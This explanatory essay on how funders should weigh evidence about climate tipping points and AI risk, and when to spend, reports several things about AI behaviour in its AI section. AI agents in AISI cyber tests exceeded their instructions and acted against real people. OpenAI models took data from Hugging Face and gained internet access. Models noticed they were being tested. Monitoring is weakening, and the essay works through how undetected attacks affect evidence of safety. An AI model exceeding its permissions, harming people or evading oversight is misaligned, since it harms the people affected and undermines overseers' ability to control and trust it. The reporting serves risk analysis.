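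In 2014, Cooke and colleagues estimated the economic value of a proposed set of more accurate climate satellites. They assumed that the world would cut emissions once it was confident that warming had passed a chosen rate. The satellites would provide the evidence for that sooner, so the cuts could start earlier. They valued the earlier start at between $2 trillion and $30 trillion, depending on the details of the decision. This far exceeds the cost of any satellite, but nearly all of the value depends on governments waiting for the evidence and then acting on it.

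Evidence about tipping points may come too late to use. In *The dynamics of learning about a climate threshold*, Keller and McInerney (2008) simulated an observing system for the Atlantic circulation. The system could detect weakening long before it could predict whether the circulation would shut down, and a confident prediction could take a century. A government that insisted on such a prediction before acting might learn of the threshold only after crossing it. Kousky and Cooke note that waiting for information has no option value in that case.

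Measurements could still be useful if funders choose them well. Bauer and colleagues found that uncertainty about the deep ocean prevents scientists from recognising a high climate sensitivity. Scientists may therefore learn more about the extreme tail from better data on deep-ocean heat than from another surface temperature record.

### Spending on measurement, emissions cuts and preparation

Some funding has followed the evidence on tipping points. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, has committed £81 million over five years to a programme called Forecasting Tipping Points. Its teams are building sensors and models for the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre, a circulating current in the North Atlantic, in the hope of creating an early-warning system.

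This is a sensible response to weak evidence, because the main problem with the existing warning signs is that the records are short and unreliable. But the programme does not itself make a collapse less likely, and ten years' warning would be of little use for decisions about power stations that run for forty years.

Spending on emissions cuts is far larger and depends much less on the chance of extreme warming. The International Energy Agency expected the world to invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy, electricity grids and energy efficiency in 2025. Much of that spending would make sense without any existential risk, since companies want cheap power and governments want to import less fuel. Ordinary climate damage justifies more of it. Cooper and colleagues' estimate greatly lowers the chance of extreme warming, but it moves the central estimate of climate sensitivity by only a few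 tenths of a degree, so it gives little reason to cut this spending.

Preparation includes crops that tolerate a different climate, food reserves and plans for moving people. It becomes more valuable as the legacy of past emissions grows, because it can help even if the threshold has already been crossed. In 2025, Iceland's government treated the possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation as a national security risk and began to plan for its effects on food, energy and transport, without knowing when a collapse might happen. Food reserves would also help after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption, so a funder can justify them without settling the dispute about the Atlantic circulation.

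## AI developments as evidence

News about AI arrives far more often than news about the climate, and it can change two of a funder's estimates. The first is its AI timelines, which are the probabilities it gives to different dates for AI reaching a given level of capability. The second is its estimate of danger, which is the probability that such AI, once built, causes an existential catastrophe. A single event can change the timelines a lot and the estimate of danger hardly at all.

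### Timing and danger

Suppose a funder's advisers are worried about AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. They think it would be more dangerous if it came soon, because safety researchers would have had less time. The table shows how two kinds of news would change their estimates.

| | Before the news | AI is coming sooner | AI is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI exists by 2035 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
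| Chance that it comes later this century | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it exists by 2035 | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it comes later | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Risk from AI built by 2035 | 6.4% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Risk from AI over the century | 10.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% |

News that AI is coming sooner and news that AI is more dangerous raise the century's risk by about the same amount, but the funder should respond to them differently. If AI is coming sooner, the risk from AI built by 2035 rises by half and the risk from later AI falls by a third, so the funder should move money towards work that gives results within a few years. If AI is more dangerous, both risks rise by a quarter, and research that takes longer becomes more valuable too.

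A report from November 2026 had this kind of uneven effect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use.

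Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster until it far exceeds human abilities. An explosion requires that better models do much more research work, that the extra work speeds up research even if computing power stays the same, and that faster research keeps producing better models. Davidson became much more confident of the first condition but only slightly more confident of the second, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

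How surprising the report was depended on what people had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi made only minor changes to earlier estimates because he had already assumed that research was speeding up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and the top of that range only just reaches the bottom of METR's.

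Outsiders also have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so for most readers the evidence is that METR's researchers reached this conclusion after seeing the data.

### What a time horizon measures

METR is better known for its time horizons, the most widely used measure of AI progress. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It does not measure how long the model can work alone.

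METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long each task takes them. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

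If h is that length and t is the length of a given task, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, and can do tasks a fifth as long 80 percent of the time. Its 80 percent horizon is then about 5.4 hours, and the same curve would put its 99 percent horizon at about 8 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately. But someone asking whether an AI could run a dangerous operation without a mistake would care more about that figure than about the 27 hours.

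The tasks are also better defined than most work, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. The people METR times are more like new contractors than employees who know the project.

### The November 2026 results

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure for METR in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

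On the old trend, the best models would have had a horizon of about six hours by then and would not have reached 27 hours until early 2028. The comparison is rough because METR had added longer and harder tasks. METR had warned in May that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month by September 2027 if horizons double every 3.6 months, but not until mid-2028 if they double every seven. For tasks that take a working year, the dates are late 2028 and mid-2030. A project that needs three years to produce results would finish before mid-2030 but not before late 2028.

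Slow progress is also evidence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly good arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. It was reasonable to lengthen timelines then, and to shorten them when progress sped up in 2026.

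Models remain weak at some of METR's newer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models to do better.

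In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support this. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. A curve through these figures gives a 50 percent time horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's.

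But the same figures don't show slow growth. In March, the success rates were 23 and 13 percent, which gives a horizon of a little under an hour, so the horizon doubled about every five months. This is a rough estimate because it uses only two groups of tasks, and researchers may have given the agents different work as the agents improved. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80 percent success rate. An adviser could reasonably conclude that AI is much less useful in practice than you would expect from METR's number, but that it is improving nearly as fast.

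### Forecasters who expected slower progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts against what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less, while the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

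Todd, whose forecasts were among the faster ones, expected in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI had scored 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters thought that METR's 80 percent horizon would reach three hours at the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026.

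Todd attributes many of the misses to one mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters were unsure whether this would last, so Todd often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued and then sped up further. Because these misses share a cause, an adviser should correct for it once, not again for each benchmark.

Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. They underestimated how well models would do in tests much more than they underestimated AI's economic effects. An adviser who now expects an AI mathematician ten years sooner should not automatically expect an AI that could overpower governments ten years sooner too. The forecasts did not cover whether AI would obey its users.

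### Misbehaviour in tests and harder monitoring

More direct evidence of danger came in August 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents had gone far beyond their instructions during a cybersecurity test and taken sustained action against real people. This happened in a small number of runs, after AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents at different organisations.

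The incidents show that current training does not reliably prevent such behaviour. How much they should raise an estimate of existential risk depends on whether people expected them. Suppose an adviser had estimated a 20 percent chance that methods for controlling AI would fail badly. If at least one such incident was 90 percent likely with methods that would fail badly and 60 percent likely with methods that would not, the estimate rises to 27 percent.

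AISI also found contrary evidence when it replayed the scenario with newer Anthropic models, which attacked less often. But their outputs also included statements that they were being tested more often than before, so their better behaviour is harder to interpret.

Suppose a safe model behaves well in 99 percent of tests, and an unsafe one does so in 60 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests. If the unsafe model recognises none of them, good behaviour is 1.65 times as likely from the safe model. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, it behaves well in 96 percent overall. Good behaviour is then only 1.03 times as likely from the safe model, so a good result would barely help to distinguish the two.

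AISI's second set of findings concerns monitoring. Developers often use one AI to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In May, AISI had predicted a decline, so an adviser who had accepted that prediction should respond mainly to the finding that some of the decline came faster than AISI expected.

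Weaker monitoring raises the risk because a monitor that misses an attack cannot stop it. It also makes a year without detected attacks weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that in a dangerous world models would attempt an average of two serious attacks a year. If monitors detect 90 percent of attacks, the chance of a year with none detected is about 17 percent. If they detect 40 percent, that chance rises to about 45 percent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls for better oversight because nobody can yet guarantee that models behave as intended.

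### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has studied why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
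|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

For the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so these figures leave out other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship. The AI experts may already have thought AI dangerous when they chose to work on it. The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates.

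In 2025, FRI scored the tournament's short-term questions. Forecasters had given probabilities for how well AI would do on three standard tests by mid-2025 and whether it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better short-term records did not have systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress is a reason to trust their timelines less, but it is weaker evidence against their 0.38 percent risk estimate.

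### Ranking questions by how much they would change a forecast

Most questions about AI that will be settled soon have answers that would hardly change anyone's estimate of extinction risk. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested a method for finding questions whose answers would change it more. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their minds, and turned their responses into 75 questions. Eight other superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 if it happened and if it did not.

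Three numbers are enough to rank a question: the chance q of a yes, the forecast p₁ after a yes and the forecast p₀ after a no. A standard measure of uncertainty about a forecast p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest at one half. The value of a question is the amount of uncertainty its answer is expected to remove,

H(p) − [qH(p₁) + (1 − q)H(p₀)].

Dividing this by H(p) gives the share of uncertainty removed. The next table applies the formula to three invented questions for a forecaster who starts at 1 percent.

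| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone almost everyone expects | 90% | 1.05% | 0.55% | 0.2% |
| A serious warning sign | 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9% |
| A near-disaster | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 3% |

The near-disaster would raise the forecast fiftyfold, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is worth a third as much as asking about the warning sign. FRI found that the experts' questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. That supports the method, although only eight people supplied the estimates, and they had to imagine how they would react to hypothetical events.

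### Why near-term answers would settle so little

Twenty-two people took part in FRI's adversarial collaboration in 2023. Half were concerned about AI, and their median estimate of the risk that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent. The other half, mostly superforecasters, had a median estimate of 0.12 percent. For two months they read each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together.

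The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found few questions whose answers would do much to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates of AI risk. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that the answer would be expected to close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between the groups.

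Conservation of expected evidence explains part of this. If two people agree on how likely a question is to resolve yes, neither can expect the answer to move the other's estimate in either direction on average, so they can't expect the gap between their estimates to close. They can expect it to close only if they disagree about how likely a yes is.

Suppose the concerned person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise their risk estimate from 20 to 24 percent, and a no would lower it to 16 percent. The sceptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a yes, which would raise their estimate from 0.12 to 0.6 percent, while a no would lower it to 0.07 percent. The sceptic therefore expects the concerned person's estimate to fall by 3.2 percentage points on average, but the concerned person expects the sceptic's to rise by only 0.2 points. The average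 size of these two expected changes is 1.7 points, although the two people disagree sharply about what will happen.

The two groups held quite similar views about the next few years but disagreed more about what would follow. The sceptics expected large changes to take much longer, thought people would have time to respond, and demanded more evidence for claims that the world would change drastically. They put the chance that AI would badly harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. This harm included outcomes other than extinction, but the similar estimates suggest that much of the original disagreement was about timing. If evidence of short timelines also shows that people will have less time to respond, it should therefore worry the sceptics more than FRI's near-term questions would suggest.

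AI may soon make this kind of study cheaper. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). But about a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in FRI's tests, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Ranking questions depends entirely on conditional forecasts, so a funder should not yet rely on AI to rank them.

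### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

In 2017, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

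Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate to act on signs of a fire because they don't want to look foolish by panicking. A fire alarm helps more by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave than by telling them about the fire. He expected no such signal for AGI, so anyone who waited for one would wait too long. Experts would keep disagreeing until very late, and even people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later.

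Katja Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that this is a poor model of how people come to take a danger seriously. People often ignore real fire alarms and often act on dangers without one. Surveys, open letters, and respected people who speak first gradually change what is acceptable to say. Grace thought people worried about AI should look for more of these partial signals and try to be less afraid of embarrassment.

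Events up to the end of 2026 support Yudkowsky's narrow claim, since no single one settled the matter. METR's report on Anthropic came closest for people already working on AI safety, some of whom began to warn that disaster could come within months. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls fears on that timescale an outlier and quotes a sceptic who thought the report left out too much.

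Public concern about AI became acceptable without an alarm, so Grace gave the better account of how it would grow. In May 2023, leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By October 2026, Zvi's *AI #189* was describing a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their worries to themselves spoke up once others had done so. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, then told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

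Yudkowsky could still be right about whether people will act in time, which matters most. Burnham asked for an international agreement that does not yet exist. If AGI arrives within two or three years, a gradual change in opinion that began in 2023 may be too slow.

A funder should treat a speech like Burnham's differently from the research behind it. Burnham relied on AISI's findings, including that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling in under five months. A funder who has already taken those findings into account learns nothing more about the danger from the speech. But the speech is evidence that governments may now listen, which could make grants for policy work more effective.

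### What resources moved, and why

Funding for AI safety has often changed for reasons unrelated to new evidence. The table lists some of the larger changes before 2026.

| Date | Change | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opened, planning to give at least $100 million that year, partly for AI safety | New wealth from a cryptocurrency exchange |
| November 2022 | The fund's staff resigned, and Open Philanthropy paused most new grants aimed at the long-term future | The exchange's collapse |
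| April 2023 | The UK promised £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI | Rapid progress in AI, and national competitiveness |
| March 2024 | The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for a similar American institute | A new government programme on AI safety |
| April 2024 | Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its own institute | A wider package of support for AI |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research | The prospect of transformative AI |
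| July 2025 | The UK and partners launched a £15 million fund for research on controlling AI | Increasingly capable AI systems |
| October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health and protection against AI's risks | A restructuring that gave it shares worth about $130 billion |

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Its two entries give very different reasons for adjusting spending. In 2022, less money was suddenly available, although the risk from AI had not fallen. In 2025, it gave a reason related to timelines but cited a general trend rather than a particular result.

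Politics also changed what the institutes did. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary complained of regulation in the name of national security, and no finding about AI prompted the change.

The organisations that had the accidents responded most clearly to new evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models took data from the AI company Hugging Face and others. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by reward. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It then resumed training them without live internet access.

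AISI likewise paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident and had resumed most testing by 1 October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. The pause meant that for a few weeks AISI learned less about the most dangerous abilities of new models, a drawback that an ordinary budget cut does not have.

OpenAI also moved staff to safety work. The time its researchers recorded on safety rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, and grew significantly faster after the Hugging Face incident. The company doesn't give the figure as a share of all its research, so safety may not have grown much relative to its other research.

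The same evidence can draw far more money into making AI more powerful. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that investors study METR's time horizons closely and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, partly hoping to continue the trend. In October 2026, the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another. At OpenAI's median of $2,400 worth of AI per researcher per day, a hundred researchers would use $20 million worth in under three months.

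New wealth may soon affect AI safety funding more than any measurement does. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its founders had promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, also pledged to donate equity. If much of this money goes to AI safety, other funders may have reason to spend less on it, even if they now think the risk is higher.

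## Spending now or keeping money for the critical period

In the two-world example, the government did best by holding its money until it knew whether a single warning sign had appeared. Some philanthropists propose holding money for years or even decades, until a critical period when it would do the most good. The money can multiply over that time, but other donors, protective organisations and the danger will also change.

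### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell has studied the case for waiting, known as patient philanthropy. The argument starts from compound growth. According to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, $1,000 invested at 5 percent a year would grow to about $125,000 in a century and $17 million in two.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, set up a fund on this principle. The charity's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes a pool of donations that starts in a cheap global index fund and grows until "an extraordinary time, need or opportunity arises". The fund began with $1 million, and Trammell joined its management committee. It will become independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

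The case for keeping money for the critical period depends on four claims: the money will grow, later evidence will show where to use it, the funder will recognise the period in time, and money will still buy protection then.

Money invested at 5 percent a year after inflation doubles in a little over 14 years, so a funder who waits that long can pay for twice as much work. But a good early grant can produce more than that. If $1 million spent on training researchers leads to $3 million worth of extra safety work over the same 14 years, because those researchers train others, the funder does better to spend it at once. This argument for spending early doesn't apply to grants with a single, immediate effect, such as testing one AI model.

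The claim about evidence is easier to accept. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the most worrying AI systems played games, and a funder who had committed ten years of funding to studying them would have had none left to study language models. But some evidence appears only if somebody pays for a trial, as with the foundation's pilot project.

Better information doesn't guarantee better opportunities either. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an earlier paper by the philosopher William MacAskill describes two opposing effects. As the world gets richer, other people pay for the best projects and leave the weaker ones. Meanwhile, researchers discover new projects, some better than any available before.

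Recognising the critical period may be harder than finding good projects. Yudkowsky argues that nobody will sound a fire alarm for AGI, which is a direct objection to any fund that waits for one. The word "extraordinary" also gives trustees no numerical threshold for spending. After waiting twenty years, they can always imagine a worse danger ahead, and they might hold the money through the period the donors had saved it for.

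Even trustees who recognise the critical period may be too late. They can buy computers or pay for emergency tests within weeks, but they can't buy ten years of research experience or a treaty that takes five years to negotiate. Governments and companies may also be spending so much by then that the fund makes little difference.

The case for a reserve depends on all four claims holding at once, so their weaknesses multiply. Suppose money doubles before the critical period and better evidence makes each dollar 1.5 times as useful. Suppose also that the funder has a 60 percent chance of recognising the period in time, and that late spending has half the effect of early spending because slow projects are no longer possible. A dollar kept back would then do 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 times as much good as a dollar spent now. If the chance of recognising the period were 80 percent, it would do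 1.2 times as much. But if the period were only five years away, the money would grow by just 28 percent, and even with that 80 percent chance the figure would fall to about 0.77.

Governments have less need to save money in advance, because they can borrow in a crisis. But training inspectors and building laboratories takes time, so governments also have to decide which work to start early.

### Which work is best done early

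Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared the value of the same hour of work at different dates. Ord's main reason for delay is "nearsightedness" about which work will turn out to be useful. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind was more dangerous, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

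Other work is worth more when people do it early. A movement that is training the wrong kind of specialist wastes less effort if it finds out in the first year rather than the tenth. An organisation that improves its management benefits in every later year. Fundraising and recruitment can increase how much work others do, and Ord suggested that an hour of early recruitment might lead to a hundred hours of later work.

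Some projects also have steps that each depend on the one before. Ten teams can't finish a ten-step project of this kind in a tenth of the time, so work on it has to start early. Ord was least sure of this point, because the business examples involved delays of only a couple of years.

Ord concluded that people should first choose a direction, build skills and attract support, and do more of the direct work later. Saving money fits this plan because the saver can later spend it on whatever turns out to matter. But Ord expected ordinary investments to grow by only a few percent a year, whereas a young movement might grow by more than 10 percent a year until it reached the people most easily persuaded. Ord's analysis therefore supports making early grants to build the field rather than holding money in reserve or funding early technical research.

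Some early research is necessary, however, to find out whether a danger is real or to make the subject respectable enough for universities to take it up. A reader added at the time that researchers are attracted by interesting research rather than by talk about doing it, which attracts people who like to talk about research.

Ord's 2014 advice also depended on how far away advanced AI seemed. The median survey forecast for human-level AI was then 2040 or 2050, 25 to 35 years away. Ord's current median for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, twelve years away. With less time left, nearsightedness is a smaller problem, and a recruit who needs ten years to become an expert is less useful. The reasoning that favoured building the field in 2014 now favours doing much more direct work.

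### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI

A funder who is unsure when AI will become dangerous has to divide its money between early and late scenarios. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that it can be a mistake to spend most on the more likely dates, because many more people will be able to work on a danger that arrives late.

Cotton-Barratt compares human-level AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). Nobody knows how much work the safety problem needs, and it could be ten times or a thousand times what people have done. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/x, where x is the total.

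Suppose the problem would receive 1,000 researcher-years of work if AI came soon and 10,000 if it came later. An extra researcher-year would then add ten times as much to the chance of success in the early scenario as in the late one. People alive in 2050 can respond to a danger in 2060 but not to one in 2030. If the two scenarios were equally likely, today's funders should therefore give more weight to the early one. This reason is stronger the more work they expect later people to do.

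The value of extra work on the early problem relative to the later one is

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

S stands for soon and L for later. p is the probability of the scenario, n is how well aimed present work is, and r is the total work the problem will receive before people need the solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates. The last row of the table belongs to a second model.

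| Comparison | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| How well aimed present work is for AI soon, relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the later problem will receive, relative to the early one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done on the later problem, relative to the early one | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so direct work on the early scenario was worth about 3.3 times as much, even though colleagues thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely.

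This first model assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. The second goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially, so a funder who raises the total done so far by 1 percent also raises every later total by 1 percent. A dollar then does more for whichever problem has had less work. If only this effect on the field's growth counts, work on the early scenario is worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on the later one.

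Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and took the results as a weak reason to work more on early scenarios. The inputs are too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

The medians are also estimates from 2015. The foundation's advisers put the chance of AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at 40 percent by 2035 and 45 percent later in the century, which makes the early scenario 0.89 times as likely as the later one. With the other 2015 medians, direct work on the early scenario would be worth about 13 times as much as direct work on the later one, and it would also come out ahead in the growth model, by 2.7 to 1. But early scenarios now get far more attention than they did in 2015. If the later problem will receive only twice as much work in total as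 the early one, the factor of 13 also falls to 2.7.

Money still in reserve when AI arrives early will have done nothing to help in that scenario. A reserve is therefore useful only if AI arrives late, which is also when other people have the most time to help. To justify a reserve, a funder needs a high chance of late AI, very good returns, or a use for the money that later donors would overlook.

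Cotton-Barratt also thought that funders would neglect early scenarios because of how the work might look in hindsight. If the chance of AI coming soon is 1 percent, people who devote their careers to preparing for it will probably look foolish in twenty years, and few want that. Such work could also discredit later warnings if the people doing it sounded certain that AI was near.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

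In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model that calculates how fast AI safety funders should spend. It treats the funders as a single funder that wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year this funder divides its spending between research and influence, and the money it doesn't spend earns a return.

A funder builds up stocks of research and influence over time. The research stock includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the funder's ability to affect how companies build AGI, through personal contacts or laws. Both stocks can lose value, for example when AI methods change or a different company takes the lead. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

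Together the two stocks determine how prepared people are. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance of success at that year's level of preparation, then adds up the results. It searches for the spending schedule with the highest total, allowing for other catastrophes that might come first.

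The next table shows the recommended average annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital. The columns describe how hard it is to make AGI safe.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3 percent a year.

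The hard column contains both the highest and lowest figures because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, a funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is likely by 2030, there is no time to save, so the funder should spend quickly and hope to reach the steep part anyway.

The model can include a final alarm, after which the funder knows when AGI will arrive and spends heavily until then. Expecting this alarm leads the funder to spend more beforehand, though one might think a funder sure of getting it would save more. Cook and Corlouer had not foreseen this result, and suggested that the alarm works like having more money at the start.

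Spending after an alarm can make earlier spending more valuable, as in a simple model where success follows an S-shaped curve. Let the chance of success be 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the level of preparation. At x = −4, the chance is 1.8 percent, and one more unit of preparation raises it by only 2.9 percentage points. If the funder knows that spending after the alarm will add two units, the same early unit raises the chance from 11.9 to 26.9 percent, a gain about five times as large.

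The effect reverses if people are already well prepared. At x = 1, an extra unit adds 15 points without the alarm but only 2.9 points with it. Expecting an alarm is therefore a reason to spend more beforehand only if preparation is still poor. The funder in the model also keeps only a modest reserve, spending 10 percent of its money in the six months after the alarm in one version and 20 percent over a year in the other.

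Cook and Corlouer published several criticisms of their own model. It handles research by other people poorly, which matters most if AGI is far off. It also keeps many features constant, such as how quickly returns diminish. The model's alarm gives the exact date, which makes it far more reliable than any alarm likely to exist. A funder who might receive a false alarm, or none, would have less reason to count on late spending.

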